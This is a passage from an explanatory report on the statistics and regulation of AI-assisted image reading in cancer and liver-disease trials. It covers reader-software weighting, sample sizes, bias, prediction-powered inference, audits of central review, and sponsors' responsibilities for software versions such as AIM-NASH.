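The calculation overstates the benefit of the combined designs if the same images are difficult for both the reader and the software. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the error variance is 8.5 at a *w* of 0.64 and 8.3 at the best possible *w*. The software alone has an error variance of 9, so adding the reader reduces it very little.

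A single *w* is also a simplification. The pathologists who estimated tumour-cell percentages shifted their estimates less towards the program's when its advice was poor. Readers who do this will be more accurate than the formula predicts. Readers who follow the software most closely on difficult images, where it is often wrong, may be less accurate than predicted.

### How many patients the software could save

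Suppose a trial measures the change in each patient's sum of diameters between two visits, and the true changes have an SD of 10 mm, or a variance of 100. Each visit has its own reading error, so the error variance is added twice. A reader working alone has an error variance of 16 per visit, which makes the total variance 100 + 2 × 16, or 132.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* mm between the arms at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

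patients per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × total variance ÷ *d*²

| Reading, with *d* = 5 mm | Total variance | Patients per arm | Saving against one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 132 | 83 | – |
| Software alone | 118 | 74 | 11% |
| Average of two independent human readers | 116 | 73 | 12% |
| Average of one human reader and the software | 112.5 | 71 | 15% |
| Assisted reader with *w* = 0.64 | 111.5 | 70 | 16% |
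| No measurement error | 100 | 63 | 24% |

Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) give a shortcut for the same calculation in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*. They divide the sample size needed with error-free measurement by the reliability, which is the share of the total variance that reflects real differences between patients. Here the reliability of one reader is 100 ÷ 132, or 0.76, so the required sample size is 63 ÷ 0.76, or 83.

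How much an assisted reader reduces the sample size depends on how many readers the trial would otherwise use. A trial with one assisted reader needs 16% fewer patients than a trial with one unassisted reader. But many trials already use two readers. Compared with averaging two readers, using one assisted reader would require about 4% fewer patients and using software alone would require 2% more, so the main saving would be in specialists' time.

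The benefit also shrinks when patients' true changes vary more. If the SD of those changes were 20 mm, the assisted reader would save 5% compared with one unassisted reader, and the software alone would save 3%, because most of the noise would come from the disease.

### Errors that repeat at every visit

These figures assume that reading errors at successive visits are independent. But a locked algorithm may mismeasure the same ragged edge in the same way each time, and a reader who can see the previous measurement may repeat its error. An error that repeats exactly cancels out of the measured change. If a share *k* of the error variance persists from visit to visit, the error variance of the change is 2(1 − *k*) times that at one visit.

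| Total variance of the change | Reader alone | Assisted reader, *w* = 0.64 | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors persist | 132 | 111.5 | 118 |
| Half of the reader's and 80% of the software's persist | 116 | 103.5 | 103.6 |
| 80% of the reader's and none of the software's persist | 106.4 | 108.2 | 118 |

In the middle row, adding a reader to the software barely changes the noise. In the last row, the software is still more accurate than the reader on any single scan, but using it alone would require 11% more patients. This could happen if small differences in scanning shifted the software's measurement each time while the same reader applied a steady personal standard. A sponsor choosing software for a trial that measures change therefore needs to test it on repeated scans of the same patients, not just check its accuracy on single scans.

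Persistence is not always desirable, because a reader who repeats the previous measurement out of habit will also miss real growth. This simple model leaves out that effect.

Readers' personal habits also do not cancel out if the reader changes between baseline and follow-up. In one of the lung cancer trials that Iannessi and Beaumont studied, the average baseline sum was 57.1 mm for one group of readers and 75.4 mm for the other. If the first group had read the baseline scans and the second had chosen and measured its own lesions on the follow-up scans, the average tumour burden would have appeared to grow by 32% even if the patients' tumours had not changed. Software that makes every measurement would avoid this particular problem.

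Readers can differ greatly in which lesions they select without changing the endpoint, as long as each reader is consistent. *CROWN*, a phase 3 lung cancer trial, included 72 patients with brain metastases at baseline. According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled early intracranial volumetric response predicts systemic progression-free survival*, a program measured 68 target lesions in these patients, while two neuroradiologists measured 32 and 51. Over 666 time-points, the program disagreed with the neuroradiologists no more often than the two disagreed with each other, and the time to progression in the brain did not differ. With so few patients, though, the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

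### When bias cancels and when it does not

For a trial that compares average changes in millimetres, the bias in the estimated drug effect is

(follow-up bias − baseline bias) on the drug − (follow-up bias − baseline bias) on placebo

Subtracting each patient's baseline measurement from a later one removes a constant bias. Subtracting the change in one arm from the change in the other then removes any bias that changes between visits by the same amount in both arms. Error that depends on treatment remains.

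| Situation | Bias on the drug, baseline to follow-up | Bias on placebo, baseline to follow-up | Bias in the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone always measures 4 mm too large | 4 → 4 mm | 4 → 4 mm | 0 |
| An update between the visits removes that error | 4 → 0 mm | 4 → 0 mm | 0 |
| Readers override more at follow-up, so *w* falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in both arms | 3.2 → 1.6 mm | 3.2 → 1.6 mm | 0 |
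| The same fall in *w* happens only on the drug | 3.2 → 1.6 mm | 3.2 → 3.2 mm | −1.6 mm |
| The drug makes tumour edges faint, and software alone measures treated tumours 3 mm too small | 0 → −3 mm | 0 → 0 mm | −3 mm |

The changes in the second and third rows cause no bias only because there is a comparison group. In a trial without one, the update would look like 4 mm of tumour shrinkage, and the extra overrides would look like 1.6 mm.

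A software update can also bias the trial arms unequally. If patients on placebo progress sooner and leave the trial, more of their final scans will predate the update. An update that affects both arms equally still adds noise. If it falls between the two visits for a random half of the patients, their measured changes will shift by 4 mm, which raises the variance for software alone by 4, from 118 to 122. Rescoring every scan with the final version avoids both problems.

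Readers might start overriding the software more often only in the drug arm, even though they don't know who received the drug. If treated tumours look unusual, readers may examine them more closely and correct more of the software's errors. Even if every correction were right, the trial would be biased because the same errors would remain in the placebo arm. In the table, this bias accounts for 1.6 mm of apparent shrinkage.

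The last row poses the greatest risk for fully automated reading. Assisted reading with a *w* of 0.64 would reduce the bias from 3 mm to 1.9 mm, provided the faint edges did not mislead the reader too. If the drug has no effect, the 3 mm bias gives a trial read by software alone a 43% chance of a statistically significant result with 83 patients per arm, and a 94% chance with 332. Reducing the noise also raises this chance, because it makes the false difference easier to detect.

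Nab and colleagues illustrate the same danger with a trial of iron supplements in pregnancy, in which the supplement raised haemoglobin by 6.9 g/L. They simulated trials in which a less accurate blood test read 5% too high. The estimated effect was 7.2 g/L when the error affected both arms, but 13.3 g/L when it affected only the women taking iron, because 5% of a normal haemoglobin level is about 6 g/L, nearly as much as the real effect. With this one-sided error, a supplement that did nothing would have produced a significant result in 48% of simulated trials instead of 5%.

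*Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet* reaches a similar conclusion for diet studies, where error that differed by treatment biased the result more than error that differed by visit. However, error that grew at follow-up in both arms raised the number of participants needed faster than error that grew only in the treated arm.

*The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (2025) provides the closest example in imaging. It reread a trial whose endpoint was the worsening over two years of mSASSS, a score of spinal damage on X-rays. Software acting as an independent reader overestimated the scores in both arms at every visit, while software acting as a supportive reader stayed close to the original results. The overestimates would do little harm to the comparison between arms if they were equal throughout. But the original trial found no significant difference between treatments,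 so this trial is a weak test of whether either design preserves a real effect.

A constant error also distorts endpoints based on percentage change, as in RECIST. If a patient's sum of diameters truly falls from 60 to 42 mm, the fall is exactly 30%, which is enough for a partial response. Software that adds 4 mm to every sum will record 64 and 46 mm, a fall of 28%, and the patient will be classified as stable. An error of a constant percentage distorts the change in millimetres but leaves the percentage change intact.

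### Errors near a cut-off

A 2 mm error matters only if it moves the patient into another category. In the earlier example, the patient's smallest sum was 50 mm, so progression begins at 60 mm. The table gives the chance of missing progression for various true sums, assuming the 50 mm was correct.

| True sum | Reader alone (error SD 4 mm) | Assisted reader (2.4 mm) | Software alone (3 mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
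| 61 mm | 40% | 34% | 37% |
| 62 mm | 31% | 20% | 25% |
| 65 mm | 11% | 2% | 5% |
| 70 mm | 0.6% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

No realistic program will help much with the patient at 61 mm. The improvement comes mostly from patients a little further away, so the benefit to a trial depends on how many such patients it has.

Random error can bias a response rate even though it does not bias an average in millimetres. Suppose a response requires the sum to fall by at least 18 mm, and placebo patients' true changes average zero with an SD of 10 mm. Then 3.6% of them truly respond, but a reader alone would report about 5.9%, the software 4.9% and the assisted reader 4.4%. These rates are too high because many more patients lie just short of the cut-off than just beyond it, so errors turn more non-responders into apparent responders than the reverse. A lower placebo response after rescoring, as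 in the semaglutide liver trial, may therefore reflect less noise, although a stricter program could also produce it.

Noise also causes bias under RECIST because progression is measured from the smallest sum so far, and the smallest of several noisy measurements tends to be too small. If the true sum is 50 mm at two visits and the reader's errors are independent, the smaller reading will average 47.7 mm, and the threshold for progression will fall from 60 to about 57 mm. With the assisted reader's smaller errors, the threshold will be about 58 mm. Noisier readings therefore tend to lead to an earlier recorded date of progression.

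Errors in categories can cost more patients than errors in millimetres. If mistakes are equally common in both arms,

observed difference in response rates = true difference × (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

If 40% of patients on the drug and 20% on placebo truly respond, and the readings misclassify 10% of responders and 10% of non-responders, the trial will record response rates of 42% and 26%. The difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16, and the trial needs about 70% more patients to detect it.

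The assumption that both arms have the same misclassification rate can easily fail. Even if the measurement error in millimetres is the same in both arms, the drug arm will have more misclassified patients than the placebo arm if the drug brings many tumours close to the cut-off. A sponsor therefore can't assume that one misclassification rate from a validation study applies to both arms.

The weighted average doesn't indicate whether a new spot is cancer, which is a yes-or-no question. In the small-cell lung cancer trial that Beaumont and colleagues examined in 2018, new lesions alone caused 53.7% of the disagreements over progression, compared with 18.5% for the measured change in target lesions.

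### Published estimates for progression-free survival

*Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* (Sjoquist, Martin and colleagues, 2022) simulated how wrong progression dates would affect a trial with 150 patients, two thirds of them on the drug. The design was based on INTEGRATE, a trial of regorafenib in advanced stomach and oesophageal cancer. The result was a hazard ratio, the rate of progression or death on the drug divided by the rate on placebo, so a value below 1 favours the drug.

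The simulations modeled random error by moving some patients' dates four weeks earlier or later, with equal probability. They modeled differential error by moving dates four weeks later for patients on the drug and four weeks earlier for patients on placebo. Each scenario had 10,000 simulated trials.

| True hazard ratio | Power without errors | Power with random errors in 20% of patients | Average observed hazard ratio with differential errors in 20% of patients |
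|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 84% | 76% | 0.49 |
| 0.67 | 63% | 55% | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 38% | 32% | 0.60 |

Each additional 10% of patients with random errors reduced power, the chance of detecting the effect, by three or four percentage points on average. Differential errors in 10% of patients made a weak drug look much stronger, changing the hazard ratio from 0.75 to 0.60.

An error rate of 20% is close to what the lung cancer data suggest. Two central readers disagreed about the date of progression for 33% to 39% of patients. At least one of them must have been wrong each time, so the average reader was wrong for at least 16% to 20% of patients. Adjudication would correct some of these errors. But the median progression-free time on placebo in the simulation was four weeks, so each error was large compared with the time it distorted. The simulation's figures are more useful for comparing the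 dangers of random and differential error than for predicting results in another trial.

In actual trials, reading errors seem to seldom change the conclusion. In INTEGRATE, central reviewers disagreed with the hospitals on 8 of 147 patients, and the hazard ratio was 0.39 using the hospitals' dates and 0.40 using the central reviewers' dates. The reviewers mostly worked from written CT reports rather than the scans, so they had less opportunity to disagree. Dodd's *Use of blinded independent central review of PFS in definitive trials* presents two larger comparisons, of 27 and 33 phase 3 trials, in which the correlations between local and central hazard ratios were 0.95 and 0.91. Readers in such trials often disagreed about individual patients, but most of their disagreements apparently did not favour either arm.

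There is some evidence that hospital doctors' errors differ between trial arms when they know the treatment. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that local hazard ratios were on average 5% lower than central ones (uncertainty range 2% to 9%), which made the drugs look slightly better. It found no such difference in response rates. Software, like central readers, is not given the treatment assignment, so it should remove this source of bias. But none of these comparisons tested whether software makes different errors on treated tumours.

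### Correcting the software with a random sample

A trial can use software for every patient and still correct for its bias if blinded specialists read a random sample. The method is called prediction-powered inference. Its formula, as given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), amounts to this for each treatment arm:

corrected average = λ × software's average on unsampled patients + (human average − λ × software's average) on sampled patients

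The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the software. Because the sample is random, the software's average should be the same in both groups of patients, apart from chance. For any fixed λ, the two software terms therefore cancel on average, whatever the software's bias, and leave the average that human readers would have found. With a λ of 0, the trial uses only the human readings.

In this hypothetical trial, each arm has 200 patients, blinded specialists read 50 of them, and λ is 1.

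| Average change in mm | Drug | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 150 unsampled patients | −12.0 | −4.0 | −8.0 |
| Software, 50 sampled patients | −11.0 | −4.5 | |
| Human reader, same 50 patients | −8.5 | −4.0 | |
| Correction (human − software) | +2.5 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Corrected average | −9.5 | −3.5 | −6.0 |

The software exaggerated shrinkage by 2.5 mm on the drug and 0.5 mm on placebo, so correcting for this reduces the estimated effect from 8 mm to 6 mm. Statisticians must calculate the correction separately for each arm, because a pooled correction of 1.5 mm would change both averages equally and leave the 2 mm error in the estimated effect.

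The correction has a price in precision. With the earlier figures for patient variation and independent reading errors, the standard errors of the drug effect would be:

| Method, 200 patients per arm | Human readings per arm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human sample alone | 50 | 2.3 mm |
| Corrected software, λ = 1 | 50 | 1.9 mm |
| Corrected software, best λ (about 0.6) | 50 | 1.7 mm |
| Human readings of everyone | 200 | 1.1 mm |
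| Software alone, uncorrected | 0 | 1.1 mm |

With the best λ, 50 human readings combined with the software give an estimate about as precise as 96 human readings alone, which is still less precise than a full human reading. The uncorrected software looks just as precise as the full reading only because its standard error ignores its bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, found on several real datasets that confidence intervals that treated the predictions as correct missed the true value every time.

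*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for choosing the sample size. When predictions are uninformative, the formulas reduce to the ordinary ones, so poor software does not reduce the number of human readings needed. Clinical research can use the approach wherever the preferred outcome is expensive to measure. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) includes the example of a study that can afford imaging results for only some participants.

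The sample must be random, and the specialists must read all of it. If they skip blurred scans, the correction will reflect the software's errors only on clear ones. ASPIRE, a group-randomised trial outside imaging, had a comparable problem. Clinicians' reports of an outcome could be wrong, and the parents' reports used as the standard came from an unrepresentative subset. *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (2025) warns that either source used alone can bias the result, and proposes further assumptions for combining them. Drawing a random sample of archived scans is much easier than persuading parents to respond, so an imaging trial has little reason to risk an unrepresentative sample.

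### Earlier audits of central review

Cancer researchers developed similar methods before prediction-powered inference had a name. Hospital doctors assessed every patient, and central readers checked a random sample for signs that the doctors had favoured one arm. *An audit strategy for progression-free survival* (Dodd, Korn and colleagues, 2011) proposed combining the two sets of readings into one estimate of the hazard ratio. The central readers can stop if this estimate shows a large enough benefit, and otherwise they read everyone's scans.

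*An audit strategy for time-to-event outcomes measured with error* (Dodd, Korn and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to five completed trials. The share of data that needed central readings depended on the strength of the drug's effect. A trial with 722 patients and a strong effect (a hazard ratio of 0.48) needed central readings for an average of 28% of its data. The other four had weaker effects and needed them for 57% to 100%. Using software for the first reading would probably not change this pattern, since a weak effect leaves less room for error.

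Another method, by Amit and colleagues, compares the trial arms on how often hospital doctors call progression earlier or later than central readers. It is easy to understand, but Dodd's presentation mentions a carcinoid tumour trial in which it consistently failed to detect bias.

Stone, Macpherson and colleagues (2015), in *Model free audit methodology for bias evaluation of tumour progression in oncology*, use the ratio of the central hazard ratio to the local one. If the local result is 0.60 and the central one 0.75, the ratio is 1.25, and the local readings have exaggerated the benefit. The sponsor chooses the largest ratio it would tolerate for the whole trial, such as 1.25, and then sets a stricter limit for the sample:

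sample limit = exp(ln 1.25 − 1.28 × *u*)

Here *u* is the uncertainty in predicting the whole trial's log ratio from the sample. In their example, with 200 of 500 patients in the sample, *u* is about 0.11 and the limit is 1.08. If the ratio in the sample is below 1.08, the sponsor accepts the local result. Otherwise, central readers read the remaining scans.

This rule has a 90% chance of triggering a full review when the ratio for the whole trial would be 1.25, and a 76% chance of avoiding one when the two hazard ratios would be equal. The chance of avoiding a full review rises to 96% with 300 patients in the sample but falls to 47% with 100, so a small audit would often lead to a full review anyway. Stone and colleagues estimate that a full central review costs up to $5 million in a phase 3 trial, and that sampling half the patients would save $1 million to $1.25 million.

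They would tolerate more bias when the effect is strong. One possible rule is to preserve two thirds of the observed benefit, which allows a ratio of 1.33 when the local hazard ratio is 0.5 but only 1.04 when it is 0.9.

A sponsor could use the same method with software in place of the hospital doctors. Hospitals often stop scanning a patient once the local doctor has called progression, so central readers may never see the scan on which they would have called it themselves, which can bias the central hazard ratio. Software would work from the same scans as the central readers, which would remove this difficulty from the comparison, although the missing scans could still bias both results. For trials with operational changes, Stone and colleagues suggest sampling in proportion from before and after the change, and a software update would be a good reason to do so.

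The regulatory precedent is encouraging but limited. According to Dodd, all the members of an FDA advisory committee agreed in July 2012 that trials should consider audits, but they did not recommend a particular method. They also advised against abandoning central review, because the possibility of a full review helps to keep local readers honest. That possibility will not make a locked algorithm measure more carefully, but it might make the readers who confirm its values more careful.

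### What happens if the human readings are wrong

All these methods treat the specialists' readings as correct. Random mistakes by the specialists mainly make the correction less precise, but the correction transfers any bias they share to the trial's result. In the example above, specialists found 2.5 mm less shrinkage on the drug than the software did. If faint edges had led them to measure treated tumours 2.5 mm too large, the software would have been right in that arm, and the correction would have introduced an error.

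The specialists must also read the sample without seeing the software's values. If they saw them and *w* were 0.64, they would record only 36% of the difference they would have found without them. The 2 mm correction would shrink to 0.7 mm, and the trial would report an effect of 7.3 mm instead of 6 mm. A consensus of several blinded readers would make the standard less noisy, but any bias they shared would remain in the correction in full.

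## Who answers for a reading

Statisticians can use a sample of blinded readings to correct a trial's average result for the software's errors, but the sample doesn't establish who should have prevented them. Each value in the trial's database involves four responsibilities. The first is for the value itself, such as a sum of 61 mm or a finding of no new lesions. The second is for the software's performance, including how often it misses small lesions and on which kinds of scan. The third is for running the reading process, which means sending the right files to the right readers, concealing the treatment and preserving the audit trail. The fourth is for presenting the endpoint to a regulator as evidence about the drug.

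| Responsibility | Confirm-or-correct reading | Independent second reader | Fully automated reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual value | The reader, as far as the charter lets the reader change it | The human reader for the human reading; the adjudicator for a disputed result | No reader; the contractor answers only for running the right version on the right file |
| Software's performance | The developer | The developer | The developer |
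| Reading process | The imaging contractor, including how readers record overrides | The imaging contractor, including keeping the two readings apart | The imaging contractor, including quality checks and failed images |
| Evidence for the regulator | The sponsor | The sponsor | The sponsor |

As the software does more of the reading, the reader can answer for less of it, and the sponsor that chose the design is responsible for the rest. Even the independent design can produce a value that nobody has signed. If the charter requires averaging reader A's 59 mm with the software's 61 mm, the trial analyses 60 mm, which neither the reader nor the software recorded.

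These are duties within a trial. Who would pay damages after a mistake depends on contracts and national law.

### What the sponsor can and cannot delegate

Under good clinical practice, the international standard for drug trials, a sponsor can delegate its work but keeps final responsibility for it. The current European text is EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Most of it took effect in July 2025, and an annex on topics such as real-world data takes effect in January 2027. According to The CRC Toolkit, a clinical research website, FDA published the revision as final guidance in September 2025.

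The sponsor's agreement with a contractor should list the tasks it hands over, and any task not on the list stays with the sponsor. The sponsor should also oversee work that the contractor passes to another company, because an imaging contractor may license its software from a developer with whom the sponsor has no contract. If neither agreement covers checking the software for missed lesions during the trial, the sponsor is responsible for that check but may not realise it.

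The guideline also calls for an audit trail that preserves the first entry and every later change, with the reason where appropriate. Nobody should switch the trail off. The logs must be interpretable, and the sponsor should plan how to review them. The sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data, because it could then make changes that nobody would detect. Each correction should carry the name of the person or computer system that made it, so a trial need not enter the software's changes under a reader's name.

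FDA recommends an audit trail that separates the reader's work from the software's in its 2018 imaging guidance, which it still lists as final. It also recommends that charters specify interpretation tools that the agency has authorised for marketing. FDA accepts an investigational tool in some situations, if the sponsor can justify it and the tool complies with FDA's rules. The people writing the charter should then review how the developer built and tested the tool.

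FDA treats the readings as source data, which sponsors must keep for at least two years after the drug's approval or after they stop supplying it for research. It also advises sponsors to consider whether readers count as clinical investigators, whose financial arrangements sponsors must certify or disclose. An algorithm developer whose fee depended on a successful trial would have a similar conflict of interest, so a sponsor would be wise to ask how the developer is paid.

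Rules written specifically for AI are less settled. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) was still a draft in late July 2026. According to Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence*, the draft sets out seven steps for establishing that a model is credible. The sponsor first defines the question and the model's exact role in answering it, and later writes and carries out a plan to test the model's credibility. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that FDA's Fakhouri said the draft covers biomarker endpoints derived from AI and that the agency "will want to know about" them.

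In January 2026, FDA (2026) announced ten principles agreed with EMA for using AI to generate evidence about drugs. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) presents them as points for sponsors to consider, including a risk-based approach throughout the technology's life cycle. A sponsor that relies on software for an endpoint should therefore expect to explain why it trusted the software at the start and how it kept checking it afterwards.

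### One missed lesion in three designs

A hypothetical patient has a scan every eight weeks. The week 16 scan shows a new 11 mm lesion in the liver, but the software does not mark it then or at week 24. By week 32 the lesion has grown to 24 mm and the software marks it. The trial records progression at week 32, two visits late.

After the last patient's final visit, the sponsor locks the database, ending routine changes so that statisticians can analyse the results. Three weeks later, the developer warns customers that this version misses faint liver lesions on scans with thick slices. The contractor searches its archive and finds the patient.

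| Design | Who could have seen the lesion at week 16 | Who signed | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm-or-correct reading | The reader, who had the scan open | The reader, for "no new lesions" | The software's output, the reader's acceptance and the time spent |
| Independent second reader | The human reader, and an adjudicator if the reader reported the lesion | The human reader, and the adjudicator if there was a dispute | Both locked readings and any adjudication |
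| Fully automated reading | Nobody, unless specialists reread this patient's scans as part of a sample | Nobody for the finding; a technician for image quality | The software's version, its output and the quality check |

In confirm-or-correct reading, the signature shows who missed a lesion but not why. The reader may have overlooked the lesion because the software had not marked it, as happened with cancers in the mammography experiments, or may have seen it and taken it for a harmless cyst. An auditor could tell which happened only if readers were asked to list on the form the spots they had considered and dismissed.

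At week 32, a careful reader who saw the 24 mm lesion might have looked back and recognised it on the two earlier scans. But the week 16 reading was already final, and a reader with no way to report the discovery would probably have moved on. A charter could let readers flag an earlier scan for a blinded reread without letting them change the locked result themselves. With such a rule, the trial might have found the error months before the database lock.

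If a human reader assessed the scans independently of the software, the software's failure alone would not have delayed the date. Either the reader also missed the lesion, or an adjudicator rejected the reader's finding. The record shows which happened, because the first case leaves two matching readings, while the second leaves the reader's finding and the adjudicator's decision. But if the software only measured lesions that the reader had chosen, only the reader was searching for new ones.

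In the fully automated trial, the technician did the job correctly, since the scan was complete and its slices were within the charter's limit. Only a sample of human readings could have revealed the fault. If the fault delayed the recorded progression in eight patients and specialists reread the scans of a random 10% of patients, the sample had about a 57% chance of including at least one of the eight.

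The developer's share of the responsibility depends on what it had tested and disclosed. If its validation report showed poor detection on thick slices, the contractor and sponsor should not have allowed them in the charter. If the developer had never tested thick slices, its validation was incomplete, but the sponsor still chose to use the software on scans outside the tested range. The reader may not have known about the poor detection or the missing tests.

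### Correcting the date after the database lock

The lock makes a correction harder but not impossible. Under EMA's text of the guideline, the sponsor should restrict editing before the final analysis. A correction needs a justification and support from source records made around the time of the original entry. The archived week 16 scan is such a record, because it shows the liver as it was that day.

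If the trial is still blinded, the contractor can send the scan to a reader who does not know why it needs another reading. FDA expects the charter to describe any rereads and the contractor to keep the original reading for comparison. If a problem during the trial requires a new procedure, the sponsor should revise the charter, document the change and identify its possible effect on the endpoint.

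After unblinding, the sponsor should change data only in exceptional circumstances, such as a discrepancy it must resolve for the results to be reliable. It has to justify the change and disclose it in the clinical trial report. The guideline also requires the investigator, the doctor responsible for the trial at the hospital, to authorise the change. This requirement is poorly suited to central reading, because the investigator did not make the reading and, in an open-label trial, knows which treatment the patient received. It would be sensible for a blinded reader to determine the date and for the investigator to authorise only its entry in the database.

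One late date probably doesn't qualify as exceptional, since moving one patient's progression date by 16 weeks would barely affect a trial with several hundred patients. A fault that affected many patients would be more likely to qualify. But suppose it delayed the recorded progression date for six patients in each arm, and the sponsor, now knowing the treatments, rereads only the placebo patients' scans. The six placebo dates move earlier, which makes the drug look better even though every correction is accurate. To avoid this bias, blinded readers would have to reread all the thick-slice scans from both arms, mixed with other scans so that they couldn't tell which were suspect. Even then, the sponsor would do best to keep the planned analysis and report the corrected dates in a second one.

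The contractor also has to deal with the cause. Gurudu and colleagues describe corrective actions such as mandatory adjudication by another reader, and preventive ones such as retraining and revised procedures. Retraining might help readers who had stopped searching unmarked parts of the scan. The contractor would still need thinner slices or a human search of every liver until the developer repaired the software.

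### What the reader's signature covers

Critics can argue that confirm-or-correct reading makes readers answerable for the software's errors. To take real responsibility for a value, a reader needs enough information and time to judge it and the power to change it. The reader who missed the liver lesion could have added it, but did not know that the software performed poorly on thick slices. If a contractor had also expected forty scans an hour, the reader would have had much less chance to disagree with the software.

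AIM-NASH's one-point rule directly limits pathologists' power to disagree with the software, yet FDA describes them as fully responsible for the final interpretation. By that description, a pathologist who sees stage 1 fibrosis but signs the software's stage 2 is responsible for an error that the rule did not allow them to correct.

The signature can also reassure other people too much. EMA worried that small changes to AIM-NASH might accumulate, and PathAI replied that the pathologist's involvement would help in evaluating them. But a pathologist sees one biopsy at a time, and an update that raised some scores by one point would stay within the tolerance. Several pathologists might each notice that scores had started to look slightly high, but none could reject them for that reason. Nobody would see the pattern unless the platform recorded the pathologists' own scores.

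People who defend the signature reply that somebody must be able to stop a bad reading, and that everyone should know who that person is. A pathologist using AIM-NASH can still refuse a slide. The developer does not normally examine each patient's slide, and the sponsor has a financial interest in the result. Specialists also sign results under rules they might not have chosen. A radiologist who measures a rise from 50 to 60 mm must record progression under RECIST, even if the patient seems stable to them.

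The comparison with RECIST is only partly convincing, because the radiologist made the 60 mm measurement and can answer for it. The critic is right about one-point errors in AIM-NASH, but the defenders are also right that a named person should be able to stop a reading. Both points can be met if readers sign only for what they were free to decide. The pathologist would sign that the biopsy was fit to score, that it showed no other disease and that no score was wrong by two points or more. The record would attribute the scores to a named version of the software and note where the pathologist would have graded differently. The developer and the sponsor would then be responsible for a one-point error.

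The same approach would not excuse the reader who missed the liver lesion. If the charter told readers to search the whole scan and gave them time to do it, the reader who signed is rightly responsible for the finding of "no new lesions", whatever the software marked.

### Reporting changes to software the sponsor does not own

EMA qualified only the locked version of AIM-NASH that PathAI submitted, and it cannot amend that qualification. The company applying to market a drug must therefore report every later change to AIM-NASH. Its application must assess the effects of minor changes, accumulated minor changes and major changes.

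The reporting period starts with PathAI's submission, which EMA received in June 2023, and runs until a drug company uses the tool. A company that begins a phase 3 trial in 2027 and applies for approval in 2030 would have to account for changes PathAI made in 2024, perhaps before the two companies had a contract. It would have to defend those changes to EMA, but PathAI has the code, the training data and the test results for them.

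Deciding which changes are major could cause disputes. EMA's examples of major changes are a relevant amount of new training data and relevant technical changes. PathAI's procedure defines a major change as any that affects safety or effectiveness. Its possible examples include security changes, enhancements to existing features and a launch in a new country. A security update might be on PathAI's list even if it doesn't change any scores. More worryingly, a series of small updates could shift the scores without any one of them counting as major. For example, three updates that each raised the fibrosis stage on 2% of slides could together raise it on about 6%.

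PathAI might need to have the tool requalified after major changes. If there are several major changes, EMA may find it impractical to assess them all within one drug's application, and it advises discussing requalification with its medicines committee before submission. PathAI would be the natural applicant because it holds the technical records, so a drug company's timetable could depend on PathAI's decision.

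EMA warned that even if the software is unchanged, a model's performance can fall over time as scanners, laboratory procedures and patients change, and that PathAI's plans might not fully address this. EMA suggested monitoring the model and retraining it if performance drops below a set threshold. But retraining could itself be a major change that requires requalification. Regulators elsewhere have discussed plans in which a developer specifies future changes in advance, but EMA found no specific guidance that could yet serve as an established framework.

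PathAI intends to send EMA test results for any change that affects the tool's safety or effectiveness before releasing the change. Its contracts with drug companies will also let it monitor the tool's performance in their trials. EMA supported this in principle but still required the full history of changes in each drug application. FDA did not mention version changes when it announced its own qualification of the tool, so a company seeking approval in both regions should ask FDA about them separately.

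The sponsor therefore relies heavily on the contract. Good clinical practice gives it grounds to demand a contractor's procedures and performance figures, but a promise of "regular updates" is not enough for a marketing application. The sponsor needs a dated list of changes since 2023, the test results for each, and notice before the next one. It also needs PathAI to keep running the trial's version until the last biopsy, since an update partway through could bias the result.

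A sponsor can also test an update without access to the code by running the old and new versions on the same archived slides. If the fibrosis stage changed on only 10 of 500 slides but nine of those ten moved up a stage, the sponsor should report the direction of the changes as well as the number, and check whether the affected slides came mainly from treated patients.
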